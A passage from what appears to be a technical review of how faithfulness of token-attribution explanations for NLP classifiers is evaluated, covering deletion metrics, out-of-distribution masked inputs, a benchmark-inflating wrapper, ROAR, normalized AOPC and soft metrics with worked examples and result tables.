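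Zhou and Shah also explain why ordinary accuracy does not have this problem. A classifier has no access to the labels it is tested against, but a deletion metric uses only the text and the model. An attribution method has access to both, so it can calculate the metric and optimize it.

They propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning that an explanation should make a measurable difference to some practical task, such as finding spurious correlations, auditing a model for fairness or helping people make decisions. They cite studies that cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of these. Ju and colleagues also want more attention to applications, such as cleaning training data, so the papers agree more in their advice than in their conclusions about metrics.

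An attribution can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed. Success on a practical test is evidence of faithfulness only if it depends on a correct account of the model. For example, if an attribution identifies a spurious cue, a developer could remove that cue from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it stops making the associated errors.

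### Optimization after Zhou and Shah

Researchers have mostly tried to fix the metrics rather than stop ranking attribution methods. Picard and colleagues propose a new baseline for images, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* normalizes its metrics and continues to compare methods.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) endorses optimizing faithfulness directly, provided the model can handle incomplete inputs. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had already trained RoBERTa on partly masked texts so that it could. Their metric masks the top-ranked words and measures how much worse the model performs than with random masking. On SST-2, beam search scored 56.4, occlusion 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and gradients 12.2.

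Madsen and colleagues expected the methods that mask words to do best, because the model had learned to handle masks. Another possible explanation, based on Ju and colleagues' argument, is that the metric also masks words. These scores are not enough to separate the two explanations. The masking methods had little or no advantage on bAbI-2, a synthetic dataset, where integrated gradients scored 40.3, compared with 40.2 for occlusion and 41.1 for beam search. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could be wrong, and that it would then create unsupported confidence in the explanations that score well.

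In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to optimize ten faithfulness metrics at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, one attribution is optimal on all ten, and they treat it as a theoretical ground truth. They then train a neural network to approximate it, partly by imitating existing attributions that do well on all ten metrics. The network had the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks, but they measured this with the same ten metrics.

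The proof also assumes that the ideal attribution exists, which requires a single list of scores to correctly rank the effects of removing every possible group of words. Ordinary models can make this impossible. Take a classifier that adds 0.2 to the probability if a review contains "great" or "superb", and another 0.2 if it contains "clever" or "witty". If a review contains all four words, removing either pair lowers the probability by 0.2, while removing one word from each pair has no effect. Removing "great" and "superb" therefore has a larger effect than removing "witty" and "superb", so "great" needs a higher score than "witty". But removing "witty" and "clever" has a larger effect than removing "great" and "clever", which requires the opposite.

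Work on language models' written reasoning is another reason to doubt that gains on one metric carry over to others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models to improve on one faithfulness metric, then measures them on others. It calls the metrics proxies and does not claim they are valid. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, reports that gains usually did not transfer even between metrics in the same family. The comparison with beam search is loose because training changes the model, whereas beam search changes only the attribution.

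To resolve the dispute, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model, and that the intended use should determine this claim. The paper leaves open whether the removal operator is part of the claim or only a source of measurement error, since the answer may depend on the setting. If it is part of the claim, the different winners in Ju and colleagues' table come from testing different claims.

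The paper's main example of the duality is a real case. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's risk score among factors such as credit history, and reporting the factors with the largest shares. The paper converts this procedure into a faithfulness metric on which the procedure's own list of reasons always scores best among lists of the same length.

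A procedure can score perfectly on that metric and still serve applicants badly. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reported factor. An applicant whose credit use had been recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone lowers the score would fix this case. But it would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting just one would change nothing and the notice would mention neither.

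## Models behave differently on text with words removed

Deletion metrics treat a fall in probability as lost evidence. But a sentence with half its words missing is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, and the classifier may behave erratically for that reason alone. If "great" is removed from a review and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, part of the fall may occur because the sentence is incomplete. Hooker and colleagues made this objection about image classifiers in 2019. The same objection applies equally to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which also remove words.

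Classifiers behave strangely when enough of the text is missing. Madsen and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa on partly masked texts, also fine-tuned it in the ordinary way and then masked every token in the test texts. Only the length of each text was left, so the ordinary classifiers should have done at least as well as one that always chose the most common class, but they did worse. Deletion curves end at the model's arbitrary prediction for fully masked text, so that prediction affects every score computed from a complete curve.

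### Social misalignment

Hase and colleagues agree that incomplete inputs are a problem, but they find Hooker and colleagues' argument too weak. For a single trained model, they say, the cause of the fall is clear: words went missing, and the output changed. To ask what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is to ask about a different model with different training data. Their own argument depends instead on what people expect an explanation to tell them:

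1. An explanation is "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it gives people a different kind of information from the kind they expect.
2. People expect a token attribution to reflect what the model learned from data about which words count as evidence.
3. They do not expect it to depend on the random seed, on tendencies the model had before training, or on technical settings such as the strength of regularization.
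4. Ordinary training data teach the model nothing about texts with words removed, so these unexpected factors strongly influence its output on them.
5. Many attributions and metrics depend on that output.
6. Those attributions and metrics are therefore socially misaligned, to the extent that the unexpected factors influence them.

Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word in an input always leaves a lone mask token, which never appears in the dictionary. If the classifier gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.2, then "excellent" has an occlusion score of 0.75. With another random seed, the mask token might get 0.9 and the score would be 0.05, even though both classifiers could have learned the same things from the dictionary.

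The second and third premises are claims about people, but Hase and colleagues did not survey anyone. Some users would want an explanation to include accidents of training, such as a reliance on the word "Tuesday" caused by an unlucky random seed. A safer premise is that people expect an explanation to describe how the classifier handles the texts it will receive, most of which have no words removed.

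The fourth premise is a matter of degree. BERT's pretraining includes masked tokens, so its response to them is not entirely arbitrary, and random seeds also affect its predictions on complete texts. The most direct test would measure how much the attributions vary between seeds, with and without training on incomplete texts. The published margins of error cannot be used for this because they combine variation between seeds with variation between texts.

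### Removal operators and training on incomplete texts

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, some removal operators should affect the model's behavior less than others. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random with each operator and measured how far accuracy fell. Removing the same tokens takes away the same information, so an operator that lowers accuracy more presumably produces less familiar inputs.

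They compared five operators: deleting the token, replacing it with a mask token, setting its embedding to zero, blocking the model's attention to it, and marginalization, which averages over likely replacement words, as Marg does.

Models were most accurate when removed words were replaced with mask tokens or blocked from attention. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with blocked attention. This counts against deletion, which many metrics use by default.

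Marginalization was regularly more than 10 points behind the best operator, which is surprising because it is the only operator that fills the gaps with real words. However, the comparison was unfair. For each of the other four operators, the prediction for a text was a majority vote over ten random removals, but marginalization is slow, so its prediction used only one. Even when each removal takes out 80% of the tokens, about 89% of the text's tokens remain visible in at least one of the ten versions, so the vote was based on much more information.

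Changing the training data helped more than changing the operator. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but with random tokens removed so that 5, 10, 20 or 50% remained. On SNLI, this raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between operators. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

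The faithfulness scores changed much more than the accuracy. The table shows SNLI results in percentage points. Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, and random search tries many random sets and keeps the best.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, with incomplete texts | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, with incomplete texts |
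|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME when the classifier is trained in the ordinary way, but worse when the training data includes incomplete texts. The margins of error do not overlap in either case. A researcher comparing the two methods would therefore reach opposite conclusions from two classifiers whose accuracy differs by less than one point.

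Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to optimize by making it easier to find a set of words that drives the probability to 0 or 1. With the new training, the comprehensiveness of random search fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, which supports this conclusion. But the new training also rewards a classifier for reaching the same answer from a few scattered words. The classifier may have learned to use more of the redundant evidence in each text, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the original scores were accurate.

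### A wrapper that inflates the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far the scores can move when nothing about complete texts changes. They put a wrapper around a classifier and an attribution method. The wrapper contains a second BERT model, the case detector, which recognizes whether an input is a complete text, only the top-ranked words, or a text without those words. For incomplete inputs, it also identifies the class that the attribution was explaining, so a task with two classes has five possible cases. The wrapper then responds as follows:

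- For a complete text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For the top-ranked words of an attribution for class y, it gives y a probability of 1.
- For a text without those words, it gives y a probability of 0 and another class a probability of 1.

Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on every training text, the top 10% of its words according to the attribution, and the remaining 90%. Each combination of classifier and attribution method needs its own detector. The attributions come from the original classifier, which matters for LIME because the altered copies it makes of the text could otherwise trigger the detector.

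Suppose the original classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 once the top-ranked words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. If the detector works, the wrapper outputs 0 instead of 0.4, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest possible value for this prediction. Sufficiency falls to 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, the best possible value. Zhou and Shah's search maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which is now 1, its highest possible value.

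The table shows results for film reviews from the Movies dataset. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but in this table lower is better, as elsewhere.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
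| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score stays at 92.4 throughout. Comprehensiveness improves far more than sufficiency because it had more room to improve. The original classifier still gave its predicted class an average probability of 77.7% without the top-ranked words, and already gave it 85.8% with only those words.

On Movies, wrapped random scores have a comprehensiveness of 0.65, while the best result without a wrapper is LIME's 0.38. The paper reports identical results for random scores on Movies and on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, so one set is probably a copying error. Whichever dataset the figures belong to, wrapped random scores beat the best unwrapped result, which is 0.09 on BoolQ.

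The wrapper also reverses the order of the three real methods on comprehensiveness, although their attributions do not change. With a perfect detector, all three would get the same score, so the remaining differences come from the detector's mistakes.

### Whether a contrived classifier discredits the metric

Nobody would use the wrapped classifier for an ordinary purpose, so its relevance to the classifiers people do use is open to question. A similar issue arose with attention, when researchers trained classifiers to have misleading attention weights without losing accuracy and took this as evidence that attention is unfaithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) object in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that a classifier with a different training objective is no longer the one people wanted to explain. By the same reasoning, the wrapper does not prove that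 an ordinary classifier's scores are inflated.

The objection does not refute Hsia and colleagues' claim, which is about benchmarks. They argue that a benchmark is useful only if efforts to improve the score also improve the technology, so they do not accept that optimizing a metric within its rules is mere "gaming". The wrapper improves the score without improving any explanation. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore unsafe as training targets and for leaderboards on which each entrant supplies both the classifier and the attributions. Fixing the classifier in advance would rule out the wrapper, but not Zhou and Shah's beam search, which changes only the attribution.

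The original and wrapped classifiers process complete texts in the same way, apart from the detector's check, and their attributions are identical. A measure of how well an attribution describes that processing should give both the same score, but comprehensiveness is 0.18 for one and 0.89 for the other. Comprehensiveness therefore also depends on how the classifier treats incomplete texts. The wrapper cannot show how large this effect is in ordinary classifiers. The SNLI results are better evidence of its size, although it is uncertain what the extra training changed.

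### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the features that an attribution marks as important from both the training and test data, then trains a new model. Because the new model is trained on incomplete inputs, if it does worse than one trained after random removal, the attribution must have found useful information.

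If it does no worse, the result is inconclusive, because other words may carry the same information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an attribution may correctly report that the classifier relied on "great". But once "great" is masked, a new classifier can learn to use "liked". Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the attributions after each round of training, in a procedure they call Recursive ROAR:

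1. Compute attributions for all the texts with the current classifier.
2. Mask the highest-scoring tokens that are still visible, amounting to another 10% of each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts, and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat until every token is masked, and compare the results with those for random masking.

To summarize the results, they divide the area between the two performance curves by the largest area that they consider possible. Let rᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, pᵢ the performance with the attribution, bᵢ the performance with random masking, and b_I the performance with everything masked. The relative area between curves is

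RACU = Σᵢ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) [ (bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁) ] / Σᵢ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) [ (bᵢ − b_I) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b_I) ]

Suppose accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 when 0, 50 and 100% of the tokens are masked at random, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 when they are masked by attribution. RACU is then 0.2/0.5, or 40%, whereas an attribution no better than random gets zero.

Recalculation matters most for long, repetitive texts. When the task was detecting diabetes from hospital records averaging about 2,200 tokens, gradients looked no better than random under ROAR. Under Recursive ROAR, their RACU was about 57% with a recurrent network and 58% with RoBERTa.

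Madsen and colleagues also checked the procedure on artificial data with a known answer. Each input has 16 features,

x = a z / 10 + d η + ε / 10

where z, η and ε are random, and a and d are fixed lists of numbers. The label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain any information about the label, and the correct order removes those four before the rest. With the weights of a linear classifier as the attribution, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct order, while ROAR did worse.

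However, this order is correct for the data but may be wrong for the classifier. A simplified version has two features, x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η. Because η is much larger than z/10, x₁ alone predicts the label little better than chance, and x₂ alone does not predict it at all. But their difference, x₁ − x₂ = z/10, always determines the label. A classifier that uses this difference depends on both features, although the benchmark's rule would treat x₂ as irrelevant.

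Retraining therefore tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure evaluates a model architecture rather than a specific trained model. A company checking its own classifier would learn how well an attribution method tends to work on similar classifiers. Every round after the first would evaluate attributions for a model the company does not use. The procedure also takes too much computation for methods such as SHAP, which would have to explain the whole dataset in every round.

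The masks can also reveal the correct label. The procedure computes attributions for that label, so it may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it visible in positive ones. A retrained classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" predicts a positive review, and its performance may rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can only make an attribution method look less faithful than it is. It could still distort comparisons, because a method that marks "bad" as important in every negative review would leak more than one that often doesn't.

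### Fine-tuning on masked text

Training a classifier once on masked texts, before evaluating its attributions, avoids the repeated retraining. Hase and colleagues did this with a few fixed removal rates. Madsen and colleagues trained their masked RoBERTa classifiers on a wider range of rates. They left half of the texts in each training batch complete. For each text in the other half, they picked a masking rate between 0 and 100% at random and masked that share of the tokens. This range covers the small removals that comprehensiveness often uses, whereas Hase and colleagues' incomplete copies were always missing at least half of their tokens.

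The procedure did not reduce performance on complete texts across 16 datasets, but it took about twice as many passes through the training data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial tasks. When every token was masked, the classifiers performed about as well as always choosing the most common class, as they should.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the masked texts were out of distribution. They compared the classifier's internal activations on test texts masked according to an attribution with those on validation texts masked at random. The test consistently found no sign of out-of-distribution inputs only with the new training. They point out that such a test can never prove that an input is in distribution. Attribution-guided masking may produce texts that random masking rarely would, such as a long review that has lost every sentiment word but kept most of its other words.

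The main advantage of this recipe over retraining is that the model tested is the model to be explained, provided that its owner deploys the version trained on masked texts. The recipe does not help someone who already has an ordinary classifier, because a second classifier trained on masked texts might match the first in accuracy but rely on different words. Its attributions would then not explain the first one's predictions.

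Training a classifier on many masked texts with their original labels also teaches it to treat a mask as an unknown word. Ideally, it then outputs the probability of each class given the remaining words. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the classifier loses when the top-ranked words are masked. After this training, that loss is a better measure of the evidence those words provided, because it depends less on how the classifier handles broken sentences.

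A metric can still give misleading scores when its model has been trained on texts with words removed. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a metric by Jethani and colleagues that uses a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant for systems that select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. Such a system could cheat by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X checks whether the evaluator can predict the correct label from the selected words, on the theory that it could not do so from a code like this.

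Hsia and colleagues defeated the metric by obtaining the classifier's prediction, then selecting the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. This method uses no information about how the classifier reached its prediction. On Movies, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. They count only a fall of more than 10% as detection, so the metric detected neither selection. The evaluator did well because the selected words are evidence for the label, but they may not be the evidence the classifier used.

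### Faithfulness only for interventions seen in training

A recent proposal makes familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an attribution faithful only in relation to a particular model, a set of interventions such as masking tokens, and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attribution scores predict the effects of the interventions to within ξ.
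- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement means |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the measured change in the model's output, Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, and ξ is the tolerance. For example, if the scores predict that masking "great" will lower the output by 0.40 and it falls by 0.35, the attribution meets the first condition for this intervention at a tolerance of 0.1. It is still not faithful if the model was never trained on text with masked words.

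Occlusion and SHAP on an ordinary classifier fail the paper's validity condition, however well they score on a deletion metric. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company with an interest in this definition, since it makes a language model that meets the condition by design. That model, Steerling-8B, meets it because it learned to reconstruct masked text from the start of its training. Its token scores are the measured effects of masking one token at a time, so they automatically match the effect of masking any single token, much as occlusion always scores best on a metric that repeats its calculation. The harder test is whether the scores predict the effect of masking several tokens together.

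Validity is a sensible requirement for claims about how a model uses evidence in complete texts, but it is too strict for claims about the effect of removing words. For example, running a spam filter on a message without the word "free" shows how the filter will respond if a sender leaves that word out, whatever the filter was trained on.

The condition may also be too weak. The case detector in Hsia and colleagues' wrapper was trained on the same kinds of incomplete text that the metric uses, so on a literal reading the wrapped classifier satisfies validity. But it was trained to recognize those texts and give an extreme answer, whereas masked fine-tuning trains a classifier to predict the label from the words that remain. To exclude the wrapper, the definition would have to specify what the model must learn to do with incomplete texts, in addition to requiring that it be trained on them.

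## Scores that depend on the model and on how much is removed

Even if a classifier handles incomplete texts well, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on how many tokens it uses and how it combines them. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with models small enough that readers can check the scores by hand.

### Perfect attributions with different scores

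Two of the models take four features, each of which is 0 or 1:

f₁(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂(x) = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Because they are linear, each feature contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are a perfect attribution. Edin and colleagues remove the features one at a time and average the drops in output, starting with the highest-scoring feature for comprehensiveness and the lowest-scoring one for sufficiency.

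| Model | Falls, highest score first | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Falls, lowest score first | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

The second model does better on both metrics only because most of its weight is on one feature. Even a poor attribution for f₂ can score better than the perfect one for f₁. An attribution that ranks x₃ first but puts the other three features in the reverse of their correct order still has a comprehensiveness of 0.80.

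The way a model combines features matters too. Two more models use logical conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

f₃(x) = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄(x) = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Removing x₁ from f₃ changes nothing while x₂ remains, so the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6. Removing x₁ from f₄ immediately lowers the output by 0.7, and the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.925. The best possible sufficiency for f₃ is 0.325, which is better than 0.65 for f₄. No single ranking achieves both of f₃'s best values, because comprehensiveness is best when x₁ and x₂ take the top two places, while sufficiency is best when the top two come from different pairs.

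Real classifiers differ in the same way. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare these scores across models. In one of them, Hase and colleagues report that comprehensiveness falls after a classifier is trained on incomplete texts. This fall is hard to interpret because the highest possible score may have fallen too. Their finding that the ranking of LIME and Anchors reverses is more reliable, because each comparison of the two methods uses the same classifier.

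### Dividing by the effect of an empty input

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, had earlier corrected for a different influence of the model, its prediction on an empty text. Their classifier detects personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors, and it labels an empty text "no attack". An explanation that highlights no words therefore has almost perfect sufficiency for a harmless comment.

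To correct for this, Carton and colleagues divide comprehensiveness by the "null difference", how far the probability falls when the input is empty, and rescale sufficiency to match. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the comprehensiveness of human-marked evidence had differed between supported and refuted claims. The correction removed most of this gap, so the gap probably came from the classifier's default prediction.

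Dividing by the null difference does not change the scores for the four toy models, because each model's output falls from 1 to 0 when the input is empty, making the null difference 1. The correction accounts for what a model predicts without evidence, but not for how the model spreads or combines evidence.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues instead compare each score with the lowest and highest that any ranking could achieve for the same model and text:

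NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This follows the paper's algorithm rather than its printed equation, which subtracts the upper limit in the numerator. That would make every score zero or negative, but the reported scores are positive. The best value is 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, and the perfect attributions of f₁ and f₂ now achieve both. The poor attribution of f₂ gets (0.80 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35), or 0.82, for comprehensiveness.

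There are two ways to find the limits. The exact version tries every ranking of the words, and a 12-word text has about 479 million rankings. Edin and colleagues count one forward pass per ranking, but 12 words have only 4,096 subsets, so storing the model's output for each subset would avoid nearly all of those passes. Even then, the exact version is impractical for long texts.

The faster version uses Zhou and Shah's beam search twice, once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest. For N tokens and a beam of size B, it requires about BN² passes, compared with N for ordinary AOPC. With a beam of 5, that is about 50,000 passes for a 100-token text. Using BERT on an A100 GPU, a text of that length took around a minute, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. The limits do not depend on the attribution, so researchers can reuse them for every method they test on the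 same model and texts.

To choose the beam size, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the limits stop changing noticeably. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG News needed 1,000, although its texts are fairly short. They suspect that the AG News models respond only when certain words are removed together, so a narrow search misses those combinations. A search that is too narrow sets the upper limit too low, which makes attributions look better on comprehensiveness than they are.

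### Which rankings change

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalization. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs switched order.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
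|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The ranking of models changed more than the ranking of methods in nine of the ten comparisons, all except sufficiency on SNLI. The largest change was in comprehensiveness on AG News, where more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places. Studies that rank models by their raw scores could easily have the wrong order.

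For a single text and model, normalization cannot change the order of two attributions, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats two criteria related in this way as equivalent, since they rank every pair of explanations the same way.

Normalization can change which method has the higher average over many texts, because it gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together. Suppose the limits are 0.2 and 0.3 for one text and 0.2 and 0.8 for another. Method A scores 0.30 and 0.50, and method B scores 0.20 and 0.62. B has the higher raw average, 0.41 to 0.40, but after normalization A leads by 0.75 to 0.35. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalization is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, but they say they tested too few models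 and datasets to be sure. Correlations as low as 0.81 suggest that normalizing can matter, at least when two methods have similar scores.

### What normalization leaves unresolved

Normalized AOPC measures how close an attribution comes to the best possible score on a deletion metric, so it favors the same feature orderings as that metric. For example, Shapley values are the same for the "or" and "and" models: 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄. Their normalized comprehensiveness is 1 for the "or" model but 0.73 for the "and" model. Their sufficiency is a perfect 0 for the "and" model but 0.27 for the "or" model. The same attribution gets different scores because comprehensiveness and sufficiency favor different orderings of features that work together.

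The measure is also undefined when the two limits are equal, as with a linear model that gives four features a weight of 0.25 each. Every ranking then has a comprehensiveness of 0.625, so the formula divides zero by zero. If a model relied almost equally on every token, tiny differences between rankings would become large differences in the normalized score.

Large gaps between models remained after normalization. DecompX, a method that follows contributions through a model's layers, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT trained on IMDB but 0.44 for RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well. The gap could also come from RoBERTa's behaviour on masked text. If some unusual combination of masks makes its prediction drop sharply, the search will find it and raise the upper limit, which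 lowers the normalized score of even a faithful attribution.

### Blanking out part of each token

Normalized AOPC uses only the ranking of the tokens by attribution score. Zhao and Aletras wanted their metrics to also reflect the sizes of the scores, and to avoid the unfamiliar inputs that removing whole words creates. Their soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency blank out part of every token's embedding, in proportion to the token's score.

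Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let aᵢ be its score, between 0 and 1. The metric multiplies each number in the embedding by a random 0 or 1:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability q

Soft sufficiency sets q = aᵢ, so important tokens keep most of their numbers, while soft comprehensiveness sets q = 1 − aᵢ, so they lose most of them. In BERT-base, which represents each token with 768 numbers, a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 of them on average in the sufficiency test and about 77 in the comprehensiveness test.

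Zhao and Aletras then apply Carton and colleagues' normalization. If D₀ is how far the probability falls when every embedding is zero, and D₀ is positive, their formulas simplify to

Soft-NC = max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) / D₀, with q = 1 − aᵢ

Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) / D₀, with q = aᵢ

Higher is better for both, so Soft-NS reverses the usual direction of sufficiency. Neither metric needs cut-offs, because every token takes part.

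The table compares the soft metrics with normalized hard versions on diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores real attributions as more faithful than random ones. Evidence Inference consists of medical trial abstracts, and MultiRC is a reading-comprehension dataset.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
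| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Both averages rise by more than 0.1, but the gains are uneven. Across five attribution methods on each dataset, the soft metric has the higher diagnosticity in 28 of 40 comparisons. Soft comprehensiveness does worse than the hard version on MultiRC with all five methods, and soft sufficiency does worse on AG News. The claim that the soft metrics are "consistently more effective" is therefore too strong. An average of 0.529 is also modest, although counting ties as failures may have lowered it.

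The soft metrics fix one fault of the hard ones, which ignore the sizes of the scores, but they may not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Models are often trained with dropout, which sets a small share of their internal values to zero at random, so light blanking may resemble their training conditions. But a token that has lost 90% of its embedding does not correspond to any word, and Zhao and Aletras did not test whether the model processes such inputs normally.

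### Controlling how much information remains

Hard metrics remove the same number of tokens whatever the scores are, as long as every explanation is a list of single tokens. When explanations take other forms, researchers have to equalize the number themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares single-token explanations with explanations made of token interactions or longer spans. Since spans usually cover more tokens, it sets the same number of tokens to perturb for every type of explanation and matches that number on average in its random baseline.

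With soft metrics, the amount removed depends on the scores themselves. If an attribution gives every token a score of 1, soft sufficiency keeps the whole text and soft comprehensiveness blanks it all out. Both metrics then equal 1, even though the attribution does not distinguish between tokens. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would not prevent this, because a method could give one unimportant token a 0 and all the others a 1. *Noiser* (2025), which presents an attribution method for language models, uses the sum of the two soft metrics as its final measure of faithfulness, so the uninformative attribution would score 2.

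*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies this bias in models that generate text one token at a time. It measures the change in the model's whole probability distribution for the next token rather than in the probability of one class. Its formula keeps each token's entire embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score and otherwise blanks it, so the average score determines the expected number of tokens kept. The table shows the uncorrected results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on IMDB reviews. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention.

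| Attribution | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
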